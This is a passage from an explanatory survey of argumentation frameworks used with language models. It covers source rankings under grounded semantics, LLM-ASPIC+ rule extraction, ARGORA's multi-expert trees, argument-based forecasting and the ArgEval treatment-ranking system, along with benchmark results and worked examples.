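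When two passages contradict each other, the system uses the ranking to make the attack one-way, from the passage with the better source to the other. This suits grounded semantics, which accepts neither of two passages that attack each other unless a third passage defeats one of them. The ranking also helps when many blogs repeat a false report, because one contradicting passage from a better source can defeat every copy, provided the system has linked that passage to each one.

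Acceptance under this rule doesn't mean that a passage is credible, however. Consider three passages about a food recall:

- A safety agency reports that the recall covers two batches.
- A newspaper reports that it covers all batches and that nobody has fallen ill.
- A blog reports that forty people have fallen ill.

The agency outranks the newspaper and contradicts it about the batches, and the newspaper outranks the blog and contradicts it about the illnesses. The grounded extension therefore contains the agency's passage and the blog's, even though the blog is the weakest source. Because the newspaper was wrong about the batches, its whole passage is rejected, including its denial of the illnesses, and that passage was the blog's only attacker. Splitting the newspaper's passage into two arguments, one for each claim, would prevent this.

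The ranking can also be wrong. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that sorts evidence into five levels: direct tests such as running code, then academic papers, then official documentation and books, then web pages, news and forums, and finally the model's own knowledge. The study uses these levels only to analyse its results. If such a scale decided conflicts, a weak or retracted paper would defeat an official record, and a careful newspaper investigation would only tie with a forum post. The system also assigns the levels itself, so when it misidentifies a source, it also gives that source the wrong rank.

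Passages from the same source can also differ in reliability. In Han and colleagues' spicy pepper example, the misleading headline and the accurate body text came from the same news report, so they would have tied in a ranking of sources. Their system, Qlt-Arg, could distinguish them only because it scored each passage, giving the headline 0.40 and the body text 0.62.

A wrong ranking does more damage under grounded semantics than a wrong base score does under gradual semantics. Ranking a passage one place too low can remove it altogether and bring back whatever it had defeated, while a slightly low base score weakens it only slightly. If the final model receives only the accepted passages, it can't recover one that the ranking wrongly removed.

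Grounded semantics often accepts every retrieved passage. In Qlt-Arg, which applies it in a similar way, this happened in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. The notes on acceptance then don't distinguish between the passages, and the model can compare them only by their credibility scores.

### LLM-ASPIC+ and written rules

A policy or statute usually consists of general rules with exceptions, and it often specifies which rule takes priority. In *LLM-ASPIC+*, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), a language model extracts the rules and the preferences among them from such text and applies them to the case. A program then resolves the conflicts with ASPIC+, an established system for building arguments from rules, and computes a grounded extension, which guides a language model's final answer.

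ASPIC+ has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which normally hold but can fail. Arguments are chains of these rules, starting from premises. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) lists the three ways one argument can attack another. It can dispute a premise, contradict a conclusion that the other argument reached through a defeasible rule, or show that a defeasible rule doesn't apply in this case. Preferences between rules determine which of these attacks succeed.

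Suppose an airline has the following policy:

1. Passengers who arrive more than three hours late normally get compensation.
2. If extraordinary circumstances caused the delay, they normally get none. This rule takes priority over rule 1.
3. A strike normally counts as extraordinary circumstances.
4. A strike by the airline's own staff normally doesn't count. This rule takes priority over rule 3.

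A passenger arrives four hours late because the airline's pilots were on strike. Rule 1 gives an argument for compensation. Rules 3 and 2 form a chain that defeats this argument, because rule 2 has priority over rule 1. But rule 4 gives an argument that attacks the first step of the chain, and rule 3 can't defeat it. Grounded semantics therefore accepts the rule 4 argument, rejects the chain and accepts the argument for compensation.

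The program needs no scores because the text supplies both the arguments and their order of priority, so a passenger who disputes the decision can point to a rule. A policy may still not specify how to compare longer arguments. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument, while the weakest-link principle treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest rule. If the policy also ranked rule 3 below rule 1 and had no rule 4, the passenger would get nothing under the last-link principle but compensation under the weakest-link principle.

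Fang and colleagues tested LLM-ASPIC+ on *BoardgameQA* (2023), a dataset of short reasoning problems with contradictory information. Each problem includes preferences that settle the contradictions, as the airline's policy does. The dataset was a sensible test for the system, but newer models solve most of the problems alone. Deveci and colleagues measured 92.8% accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, with no argumentation program, which leaves little room for a formal component to improve the answers.

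The program is more useful when many rules interact. In one of Deveci and colleagues' own tests, a model must work out from a set of formal rules which claims stand under grounded semantics. Qwen3.5-27B got every claim right in 72.5% of problems at the five simplest levels, but in only 10% at the five most complex. An ASPIC+ program computes these answers exactly. Stronger models' accuracy drops less as complexity rises. Averaged over all twelve of the benchmark's tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 88% of the problems at the simplest levels and 77% at the most complex.

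### Rules lost in translation

An exact program still gives wrong results if it receives wrong rules, and even small errors in extracting the airline's policy can have large effects. If the model overlooks rule 4, the passenger gets nothing. If it extracts rule 4 but misses its priority over rule 3, the two rules attack each other and grounded semantics accepts neither. The chain against compensation and the argument for it then both remain undecided.

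Losing the word "normally" can be just as serious. If the model translates rule 1 as a strict rule, ASPIC+ allows no attack on its conclusion, and every late passenger gets compensation whatever the cause. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such arguments in ordinary language, uses a variant in which arguments can also contradict conclusions drawn by strict rules. But in both versions, an argument built entirely from facts and strict rules is meant to be beyond doubt. To prevent a similar error, the fact-checking prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes an instruction not to add words such as "normally", "always" or "only" to a claim to make it fit the evidence.

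Mismatched wording can break a chain of rules even when every rule is present. If the model records the fact as "pilots' strike" and the condition of rule 4 as "strike by own staff", the program doesn't treat the first as a case of the second, so rule 4 never applies, just as if the model had left it out. This is the old problem of the couch potato, which researchers once solved by writing the missing definitions by hand.

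In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) present a system in which a model translates a problem into answer set programming, a different formal language for rules with exceptions. A solver runs the program, and the model reads the output and decides whether to revise the program or accept the result. The model's first translations were often flawed, and they found that this cycle of revision contributed more to accuracy than any other part of the system.

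In a test of five models on 200 problems from *BoardgameQA*, average accuracy was 84.7% when the models answered alone and 82.4% when they used the solver. The four models trained to reason at length improved from 88.0% to 92.0% with the solver. These averages imply that the fifth, DeepSeek V3, fell from 71.3% to about 44%. A formal solver can therefore make a weaker model much less accurate, because the model has to write correct code for a problem it could often have answered directly.

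The results were very different on another dataset, where the rules allow several consistent outcomes. The solver raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 90.5% on questions about whether a conclusion holds in all of the outcomes, and from 52.9% to 81.0% on questions about whether it holds in at least one. Ishay and Lee think *BoardgameQA* is easier for models because each problem states its priorities outright, and add that the models may have seen that dataset in training.

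Feedback from a solver helps most with errors that cause a visible failure, such as code that won't run or rules that produce no answer. A program that omits rule 4 still runs, but it denies the passenger compensation. In Ishay and Lee's system, the model checks whether the output is correct, so it may accept a result consistent with its own misinterpretation of the policy. A person can catch the error by comparing the extracted rules with the original policy. That is easy with four rules, but for a long statute it would require much of the work that made hand-built graphs rare.

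## Graphs built by several models

A graph built by one model contains only the reasons that model generates, and it may include no arguments against the model's mistakes. Several research groups have therefore used multiple models, or one model in several roles, to generate arguments about the same decision.

### What a second model can add

A second model may add a point that the first one missed. It may also make different mistakes, so one model's output may include a good objection to a false argument from the other. The benefit depends on how independent the mistakes are. If three models are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they always make the same errors.

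Copies of one model are closer to the second case, because they learned the same misconceptions from the same training text. Giving each copy a role, such as physician or statistician, may change which facts it brings up without correcting those misconceptions. However, *ARGORA* describes a test in which three copies of Qwen3-14B in expert roles identified a made-up report of a ransomware attack as fake, while the same model working alone and two larger models classified it as real. The test used only one report, in which the researchers had planted inconsistencies. They also acknowledge that discussion can't guarantee a true answer when all the expert models share a misconception.

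Ng and colleagues use Llama, Mistral and Phi to write the arguments. These models come from different companies, so they should share fewer errors. Han and colleagues instead draw a range of reasons from the speakers in real debates.

### How ARGORA builds its trees

ARGORA starts with a question instead of a claim. A coordinating model, the orchestrator, chooses the expert roles and writes a prompt for each expert. The system then works in five steps:

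1. Each expert answers the question without seeing the other answers, so that the first answer can't sway the rest. Every differently worded answer becomes the root of its own tree.
2. All the experts say whether they agree with each answer and why. Their reasons become its supporters and attackers.
3. The experts review one another's reasons, which adds a second layer of supporters and attackers.
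4. An expert whose reason came under attack can reply by attacking the criticism.
5. The orchestrator gives every argument a base score. A gradual semantics, by default DF-QuAD, computes the strength of each root, and the strongest answer wins.

Experts who share a model tend to repeat one another, so a filter removes near-duplicates from each new layer. A small language model scores how similar the texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. The filter drops an argument if its similarity to anything in the layer above is greater than 0.7. It then drops arguments too similar to one it has already kept under the same parent. If the first check would remove every new argument, the filter keeps the least similar one.

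Text similarity doesn't reliably show whether two arguments make the same point, since a statement and its denial use nearly the same words. In the Kepler example, the reply that precise historical records do exist is worded much like the objection that they don't. The filter could therefore discard the reply as a repetition, even though the reply raised the claim's score from 0.575 to 0.89.

### Finding the arguments that mattered

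ARGORA measures an argument's impact by deleting the link from the argument to its parent and recomputing the root's strength without changing any base scores. The impact is the root's original strength minus its new strength. Deleting the link also cuts off everything below the argument.

Suppose one expert answers that Spain banned Kepler's works and another answers that it never did. The first answer has a base score of 0.5 and the three arguments from the earlier example: the past controversy supports it (0.85), the lack of precise records counts against it (0.70), and the claim that the records exist counters the second argument (0.90). Its strength under DF-QuAD is 0.89. The second answer has no arguments for or against it and a strength of 0.60.

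| Deleted link | New strength of "banned" | Impact | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | – | Banned |
| Past controversy | 0.465 | 0.425 | Never banned |
| Missing records, along with the reply | 0.925 | −0.035 | Banned |
| Reply that the records exist | 0.575 | 0.315 | Never banned |

The first answer wins only with both the controversy and the reply. The objection still has a small negative impact on that answer.

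These impacts are not shares of the credit, since they add up to 0.705 and the arguments together raised the answer by only 0.39. Duplicates can also hide an argument's importance. If the tree contained the point about the controversy twice, deleting one copy would lower the root by only 0.064, because the remaining copy would have almost the same effect as both together. Each copy would look unimportant, but the answer would lose if both were deleted. This is one reason for the filter.

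The system also reports how close the result was. In an example from *ARGORA*, the winning answer has a base score of 0.55, against 0.70 and 0.72 for its two main rivals. Its arguments raise its score to 0.71, while the rivals' scores fall to 0.68 and 0.69. The system's report describes the result as fragile because a slight change in one argument's score could reverse it.

### The override

The answer that scores highest in the graph can be wrong even when the calculation is correct. ARGORA therefore also uses the orchestrator as a language-model judge. The judge reads the answers and a shortened transcript of the discussion, but not the graph or its scores, and gives each answer a confidence score. ARGORA converts these confidence scores into shares that add up to 1, and does the same with the answers' strengths from the graph.

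In the Kepler example, the graph gives "banned" a share of 0.60 and "never banned" 0.40. Suppose the judge gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The judge can override the graph only if its share for its top answer is at least as large as the graph's share for the graph's top answer. Here it is, at 0.70 against 0.60. The system then looks for a single link whose deletion would make the judge's top answer win in the graph. If there are several, it chooses the one that brings the graph's shares closest to the judge's, with a small penalty for changing the strengths of other arguments. It deletes the link only if the resulting graph scores better on these two criteria than the original.

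Two deletions would work in this case. Removing the point about the controversy changes the shares to 0.44 and 0.56. This is closer to the judge's view than the result of removing the reply, and it changes the rest of the tree less. The system therefore deletes that link and answers "never banned". The edited graph is a poor explanation of the decision because the judge found no fault in the argument about the controversy, and the system removed it to produce the judge's answer.

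The override hardly affects accuracy. When GPT-4o mini took all the roles, the judge and the graph chose different answers on only 136 of 2,454 test questions, and the overrides produced a net gain of two correct answers. With GPT-5 mini, they produced a net loss of one correct answer across 1,454 questions. The judge probably adds so little because the same model wrote and scored the arguments.

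### Errors corrected and errors introduced

The 2,454 questions come from seven multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, MedQA covers medicine, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science. The other three belong to MuSR, in which the model reads a long story and works out who committed a murder, where someone would look for an object, or how to assign people to tasks.

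The table compares ARGORA, run with three experts and no override, against a direct answer and a majority vote over three answers that GPT-4o mini reasoned out separately. The last two columns compare the answer that has the highest base score before any arguments count with the answer that wins after the semantics has run.

| Test | Direct answer | Majority vote | ARGORA | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
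|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.638 | 20 | 11 |
| MedQA | 0.796 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 14 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.792 | 0.824 | 0.882 | 8 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.394 | 0.459 | 0.450 | 12 | 10 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 0.612 | 0.632 | 0.664 | 14 | 7 |
| MuSR, object placement | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.523 | 7 | 11 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 0.536 | 0.532 | 0.564 | 9 | 8 |

The arguments can change the outcome only when the experts disagree, which happened on 635 questions. The arguments corrected an error on 84 of these (13%) and introduced one on 56 (9%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although MedQA is the only individual test where it is statistically significant.

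Over all the questions, ARGORA was right 69.1% of the time and the majority vote 66.8%, a difference of 56 questions. The argument graph accounts for a net 28 of them. The system would have gained the other 28, nearly all from TruthfulQA, by ignoring the arguments and choosing the answer with the highest base score. On TruthfulQA, the base scores alone were right 87.4% of the time.

The vote also takes much less computation. *ARGORA* describes it as matched in computation, but only the number of experts is the same. The vote takes three calls to the model, plus one to break a tie. If three experts give three different answers, ARGORA can make 21 calls for the answers, reasons and reviews, and then more for the replies and scores.

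The researchers repeated the five hardest tests with a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, and five experts. ARGORA had led the majority vote by about two points on these tests with GPT-4o mini, but with GPT-5 mini both were right about 72% of the time. The arguments again corrected more errors than they introduced, 75 against 52, but that does not guarantee that ARGORA is more accurate than the vote. On team allocation, for example, the arguments corrected 17 errors and introduced three, yet the vote was right 79.6% of the time and ARGORA 78.0%.

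### Forecasts from different sources of evidence

ARGORA's experts differ only in their roles. Agents can also differ in the evidence they see, which is especially useful in forecasting because a single source is unlikely to contain everything relevant. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd's. But a median doesn't include the reasons behind the forecasts. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, had already proposed a method in which people or programs argue about an event's probability before the system combines their forecasts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes that most forecasting systems still use a single agent.

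In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025), each agent builds its own tree for a claim about the future, and the system then merges the trees. One kind of agent is a plain ArgLLM with no source. Another is an ArgLLM that reads summaries of five articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian* before it writes its arguments. The system merges two arguments if both attack or both support the same parent and their similarity is at least 0.5. The merged argument gets the average of their base scores or, in another version, the higher one. Unlike ARGORA's filter, this method can't treat an objection as a copy of the argument it attacks.

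Suppose two agents consider whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Both object that wages are still rising, but the first agent rates this objection at 0.2 and the second at 0.7. The second agent backs it with two similar points, rated 0.3 and 0.1. The first agent cites falling inflation (0.8) in favour of a cut, and the second cites rising unemployment (0.4). The scores come from an example by Gorur and colleagues.

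With a neutral root, the first agent's tree gives the claim a strength of 0.80 and the second's gives it 0.29. After merging, the objection has a base score of 0.45, which its backing raises to 0.56. The two supporting arguments have a combined strength of 0.88, so the claim ends at 0.66 and the forecast is "true". Using the higher score for each merged argument would put the claim at 0.545. Neither version makes an objection stronger when two agents think of it separately. This is right for copies of one model, but it loses information if the agents are independent.

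### How accurate the forecasts were

Gorur and colleagues used 2,923 claims from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 from a similar site, Metaculus. They chose six models whose training ended before the events in the claims. The table gives average accuracies for trees of depth 1. Results for single models are averaged across all six, and results for pairs are averaged across all combinations of two different models. When arguments are merged, the new argument's score is the average of their scores.

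| Agents | Good Judgment, neutral root | Good Judgment, scored root | Metaculus, neutral root | Metaculus, scored root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no source | 0.727 | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.703 |
| One, *New York Times* | 0.705 | 0.658 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| One, *Guardian* | 0.712 | 0.715 | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Two, no source | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.692 |
| Two, one per newspaper | 0.680 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.760 |

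The articles raised accuracy by five to six points on Metaculus. Mistral's accuracy rose the most, from 0.61 to 0.79 with a neutral root and either newspaper. On Good Judgment, the articles made little difference or lowered accuracy. The Metaculus gain may overstate how well the system predicts, because the system could use any article published before a question closed, including some that may have appeared when the outcome was already nearly certain.

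Adding a second agent helped less than adding a source. Pairs of models with no source were more accurate than each of their members alone in only eight of 60 comparisons, all with a scored root. Different models also didn't always produce different arguments. On Good Judgment, when Mixtral read the *Guardian* and Mistral read the *New York Times*, 91% of their supporting arguments and 96% of their attacking arguments overlapped. For Gemma and Gemma 2, the overlap was zero.

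The results can't show what a second copy of the same model adds. When two agents shared a model but had different sources, the pair's accuracy at depth 1 matched that of one agent alone to the percentage point. This happened with every model except Gemma, on both sets of claims. The results for three agents at depth 1 are also suspicious, because averaging the scores and taking the highest score gave the same accuracy in every case. These matches suggest that the calculation left out some agents.

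At depth 2, the additional agents did change the results, often for the worse. The next table compares one agent that has no source with three agents that use the same model. Of the three, one has no source and the other two each use a different newspaper. The claims are from Metaculus, and the merged arguments again have averaged scores.

| Model | One agent, neutral root | Three agents, neutral root | One agent, scored root | Three agents, scored root |
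|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemma | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

An accuracy of 0.35 is worse than guessing, so merging the trees probably pushed many verdicts towards the less common answer. Gorur and colleagues attribute similar losses with two agents to irrelevant arguments in the second layer. Saturation may also contribute, since merging trees puts more arguments on each side. Scoring the root prevented the collapse, presumably because it kept the model's direct estimate of the claim.

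Some mixed teams did better than any of their members alone. With a scored root, a team of Mistral without a source, Gemma with the *New York Times* and GPT-4o mini with the *Guardian* reached 0.80, compared with 0.67, 0.74 and 0.76 for the three alone. But with more than 200 possible teams, some would beat all their members by luck.

The study doesn't compare the merged graph with a vote or an average of the agents' separate forecasts, so it can't show whether merging the arguments is better than merging the forecasts. For ordinary claims, Ng and colleagues compared a merged tree with a majority vote over separate trees, using the same models to write and score the arguments. They report that the merged tree can be significantly more accurate.

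## Choosing among several options

Most of the systems described so far judge whether one claim is true. A doctor choosing a treatment has to compare several options, where taking one can rule out another and the reasons for each depend on the patient and the goal of treatment. ArgLLM can handle such a choice if someone turns each option into a claim, but it then builds a separate tree for each option, with no links between them, and the model has to write all the trees again for the next patient.

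### Reasons for beliefs and reasons for actions

A theory of deciding by arguments existed well before language models. One of its standard examples is a patient with colon polyps who has to decide whether to have surgery. Polyps can lead to cancer, which is an argument for the belief that the patient may have cancer. If so, surgery would save the patient's life. This is an argument for an action, and it depends on the belief. Surgery also has side effects, which is an argument against having it.

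Amgoud (2012), in *A unified setting for inference and decision*, points out that an argument for a decision and an argument against it need not conflict. Surgery may both save the patient's life and cause side effects, so neither argument refutes the other and the patient has to weigh them. Reasoning about a decision also ends with an order of preference among the options, whereas reasoning about beliefs ends with statements that the reasoner accepts as true.

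*Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2009) sets out a general framework with two steps. The first step applies a semantics such as Dung's to all the arguments, both for beliefs and for options. If a biopsy shows that the polyps are harmless, this step eliminates the argument for surgery because it depends on a belief that the biopsy has refuted. The second step compares the options in pairs, using only the remaining arguments. The framework also separates goals, which the decision maker wants to achieve, from rejections, which are outcomes to avoid. An argument for an option can be that it achieves a goal or avoids a rejection, and an argument against it can be that it misses a goal or leads to a rejection.

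The second step needs a principle for comparing the arguments, and the choice of principle can determine the decision. Suppose surgery has two arguments for it and two against, while waiting has one for it and none against. A unipolar principle uses only one side, so the result is surgery if it counts the arguments in favour and waiting if it counts those against. A bipolar principle uses both sides. Subtracting the number of arguments against each option from the number in favour gives waiting. A non-polar principle merges everything about an option into a single overall argument before comparing options. A gradual semantics, which gives each option one number, comes closest to a non-polar principle.

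*Comparing sets of positive and negative arguments* tested seven such rules against the choices that 62 people made in 33 situations. The rules that count arguments predicted the choices best, especially one that lets arguments for and against the same option cancel out. DF-QuAD differs from these rules because each further argument on one side adds less than the one before. A ranking that departs from people's habits may be harder for a user to follow, though those habits are not necessarily a good standard for a medical system.

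Arguments also differ in strength. Amgoud gives each argument about an action two values, one for the certainty of its beliefs and one for the importance of its goal, and ranks arguments by the lower of the two. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 therefore beats one with certainty 1 and importance 5, by 2 to 1. If the values were added instead, the second argument would win by 6 to 5. Amgoud concedes that the rule is open to discussion because it gives certainty and importance equal weight. Someone may prefer an argument that is certain but has small consequences to a rather implausible one about a very important goal. A base score is a single number, so it doesn't show how certainty and importance were combined.

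### One reusable graph per option

ArgEval, which Dejl, Williams and Toni present in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, writes its graphs once for a whole field of decisions and then reuses them for every case. It works in five steps:

1. List the options. A language model reads policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and builds a hierarchy of the options they mention. It records which passages mention each option.
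2. Build a general graph for each option. The model reads the passages about that option and writes arguments for and against it, with a base score for each argument and a condition for when it applies. A further call translates the conditions into a form that a program can check, and adds the details they require to a shared list.
3. Read the case. The model extracts the listed details from a description of the case.
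4. Drop the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet, along with everything below them in the tree.
5. Compute the strength of each root with DF-QuAD, and rank the options by strength.

In one example, an argument against surgery for a brain tumour applies only if the tumour involves an "eloquent" structure or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale. Damage to an eloquent structure would take away an ability such as speech or movement. The Karnofsky scale rates how well a patient copes with daily life, from 0 to 100.

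Suppose this argument against surgery has a base score of 0.9, the root is neutral, and the graph also contains an argument that applies to everyone, with a base score of 0.8, that surgery prolongs survival. For a fit patient whose tumour lies elsewhere, the system drops the argument against surgery, and surgery's final score is 0.90. For a patient whose tumour involves an eloquent structure, both arguments remain, and the final score is 0.45. If the model fails to identify the structure as eloquent, surgery also scores 0.90 for this patient, even if the base scores are well chosen.

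In the same example, a contraindication weakens an option without ruling it out. Even if the argument against surgery had a base score of 1, surgery would end at 0.40. A harmless but fairly useless treatment with a supporter at 0.3 and an attacker at 0.6 would end at 0.35, below an operation that the patient must not have. A designer can prevent this by letting the contraindication also attack the argument supporting surgery, which brings surgery down to 0.

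Comparing separate trees is also difficult because the model chooses how many arguments to write, and each added supporter raises an option's DF-QuAD score. An option with two supporters scored 0.6 each and no attackers ends at 0.92, while one with four such supporters ends at 0.99. A treatment that the guidelines discuss at length could therefore outrank an equally good one that they cover briefly.

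### Argument schemes and critical questions

An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument. It lists the premises, the conclusion, and critical questions that identify ways the argument can fail. In *Argumentation for Decision Support*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil describe an earlier system for reasoning about a patient's medical treatment. Their scheme for actions runs as follows: in these circumstances, we should take this action, which will bring about a new state of affairs, which will achieve a goal, which will promote a value. An opponent can challenge any step, for example by arguing that the circumstances are different, that the action may not have the expected effect, or that another value matters more.

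ArgEval can work with or without a scheme. The one its designers wrote for brain tumours recommends a treatment if it gives the patient a net medical benefit and compares well with the alternatives it excludes. It has three critical questions:

1. Is the patient free of contraindications to the treatment?
2. Do the clinical guidelines establish that it would give this patient a net benefit?
3. Is there no incompatible alternative with a better balance of benefit and risk for this patient?

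The model receives the scheme as input when it writes the arguments, and a "no" to any of the questions is grounds for an attack. Without the scheme, a model could write several arguments about effectiveness without addressing the alternatives.

When each option has its own graph, a reason against one option may not raise the score of another, even if the two exclude each other. For example, the graph for a 60-gray course of radiotherapy (a gray is a unit of radiation dose) may contain the argument that 40 grays suit elderly patients better. But this argument has its own base score, which doesn't depend on the graph for the 40-gray course. If a doctor adds a reason against 40 grays to the 40-gray graph, the score for 60 grays doesn't change. In the older example of diuretics and beta-blockers, the two treatments attack each other, so a reason against one automatically helps the other.

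### The test on brain tumours

The designers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They picked out the relevant pages of four clinical guidelines by hand, then used a model to split these into 67 passages and find 179 treatments. They left out combinations of treatments and kept nine that at least three guidelines mention. An oncologist judged that the nine cover the most common single therapies, along with some less relevant ones.

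The researchers constructed the patients from five details. The oncologist chose four that affect treatment (age, a genetic marker in the tumour, the Karnofsky score and the tumour's location) and a range of values for each. The researchers added the patient's sex, which should make no difference, and a language model turned each of the 360 possible combinations into a short description. A set of rules, which the oncologist helped to write and reviewed, then labelled each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", giving 3,240 labels. Each patient appears once as a man and once as a woman, so only half of the labels cover medically distinct cases.

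The main measure is the match rate, the share of scores that fall in the band for their label. The bands are 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended". If the end points count, all three bands include 0.5, so a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label without distinguishing between treatments. A second measure avoids this by comparing the system's ranking of the nine treatments with the ideal ranking. It gives the most weight to the top places, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

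The researchers used two small open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The plain model read the guideline passages and the patient's description, reasoned, and scored one treatment at a time. An adapted ArgLLM wrote a new tree for every patient and treatment. ArgEval had eight variants for each model, with trees of depth 1 or 2, a neutral or scored root, and with or without the scheme. The table gives the variants with the highest and lowest match rates. Token counts are in millions and exclude the initial listing of treatments.

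| Model | Method | Match rate | Ranking | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Plain model | 0.878 | 0.958 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgLLM, best | 0.868 | 0.963 | 80.4 | 19.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, best | 0.849 | 0.942 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, worst | 0.443 | 0.929 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Plain model | 0.863 | 0.953 | 17.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgLLM, best | 0.862 | 0.974 | 79.0 | 21.7 |
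| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, best | 0.882 | 0.977 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, worst | 0.628 | 0.896 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The best ArgEval variant had the highest match rate, at 0.882. It matched about 14 more labels out of 3,240 than the better plain model, and about 61 more than the plain version of its own model. But only one of the other 15 variants beat the plain version of its own model. A hospital would have to choose a variant in advance, and most choices would have done worse than asking the model directly.

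The spread is wide because ArgEval uses the same nine graphs for all 360 patients. One bad graph can spoil a ninth of the labels, or 11 percentage points, whereas each mistake by an ordinary model affects only one patient.

Scoring the root lowered match rates the most, from an average of 0.807 with a neutral root to 0.655, although it usually helped in claim verification. The researchers suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The measure also favours neutral roots, because a root with no applicable arguments stays at 0.5. The scheme raised the match rate in six of eight comparisons, but in the four with a neutral root it raised the rate twice and lowered it twice, for an average gain of less than one point.

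ArgLLM never matched more labels than the plain model, but all eight of its versions ranked the treatments better. Only four of ArgEval's 16 variants ranked them better than the plain model. Weighing the arguments again for each patient may therefore help more with ranking the treatments than with scoring each one.

ArgEval's token savings are much clearer. The best variant read about a seventh as many tokens as the plain version of the same model and wrote about a quarter as many. The plain model has to reread the guideline passages for every patient, whereas ArgEval reads them while it builds the graphs and then does little more than extract a few details for each new patient. For a handful of patients, building the graphs could use more tokens than it saves.

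Rule-based labels suit ArgEval rather well because the rules behind them test the same kinds of details as ArgEval's conditions, such as age and Karnofsky score. The descriptions contain every detail the rules need, without the other illnesses and missing test results that complicate real records. The test shows that the system can recover a fairly simple policy from long guidelines, which is useful, but it doesn't show that patients would receive better treatment.

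### Correcting the graph after one case

Because all cases share the same graphs, correcting an error for one patient can correct it for others. To test this, the researchers examined the output of a variant with a moderate match rate (gpt-oss-20b, depth 1, a neutral root and the scheme) for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The variant correctly ranked 40 grays of radiotherapy first, but it ranked 60 grays and surgery, both unsuitable, above the drug temozolomide, a possible treatment.

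The graph for 60 grays contained two attackers, based on the correct claim that elderly patients usually do better with 40. Four supporters, based on the claim that 60 grays suit patients in good general condition, outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the attackers' base scores and lowered the supporters', which brought the option's score just below 0.5. This edit should do little harm to younger patients, because if the attackers apply only to the elderly, a younger patient's graph contains only supporters and the option's score stays above 0.5.

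Surgery needed a different correction. The graph already contained the right contraindications, but the model that read the case had failed to identify them as applying to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two details in the shared list, and the model then extracted those details correctly. Because this edit changed a language model's instructions, its effect on other cases was harder to predict than that of changing a base score.

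Both edits, which came from examining one case, together raised the match rate over all 360 patients from 0.801 to 0.878, or about 250 more matching labels. The ranking measure rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The edited system slightly outperformed every other method that used the same model, although it matched only about three more labels than the plain model.

The researchers tested the edits on a set of patients that included the case they had corrected, and many patients in that set share the same few values. A third have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or 85 years old, so the same two mistakes were bound to recur. Some of the gain may also come from scores that moved slightly across the 0.5 boundary. A stronger test would have a doctor edit the graphs after seeing a few cases and then measure the results on new patients from a hospital's records. The experiment does show that an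 error in a shared graph is worth finding, and that a person can find it by reading six arguments.

### Evaluative AI

ArgEval ranks the options from best to worst. Some researchers doubt that a system should recommend anything. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed Evaluative AI, which would show the user several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and leave the choice to the user. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that when a system recommends an answer and then explains it, people may fixate on the recommendation, and either rely on it too much or dismiss it without much thought.

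Yin and colleagues argue that weighted argument graphs are suited to choosing among several options. In their three-layer example, symptoms and test results support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia and asthma, which in turn support or attack treatments. With every base score at 0.5 and every edge weight at 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. A system with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would recommend none of them, but a ranking would still put antiviral drugs and antibiotics first. Because the base scores are equal, a positive laboratory test starts with the same score as a cough.

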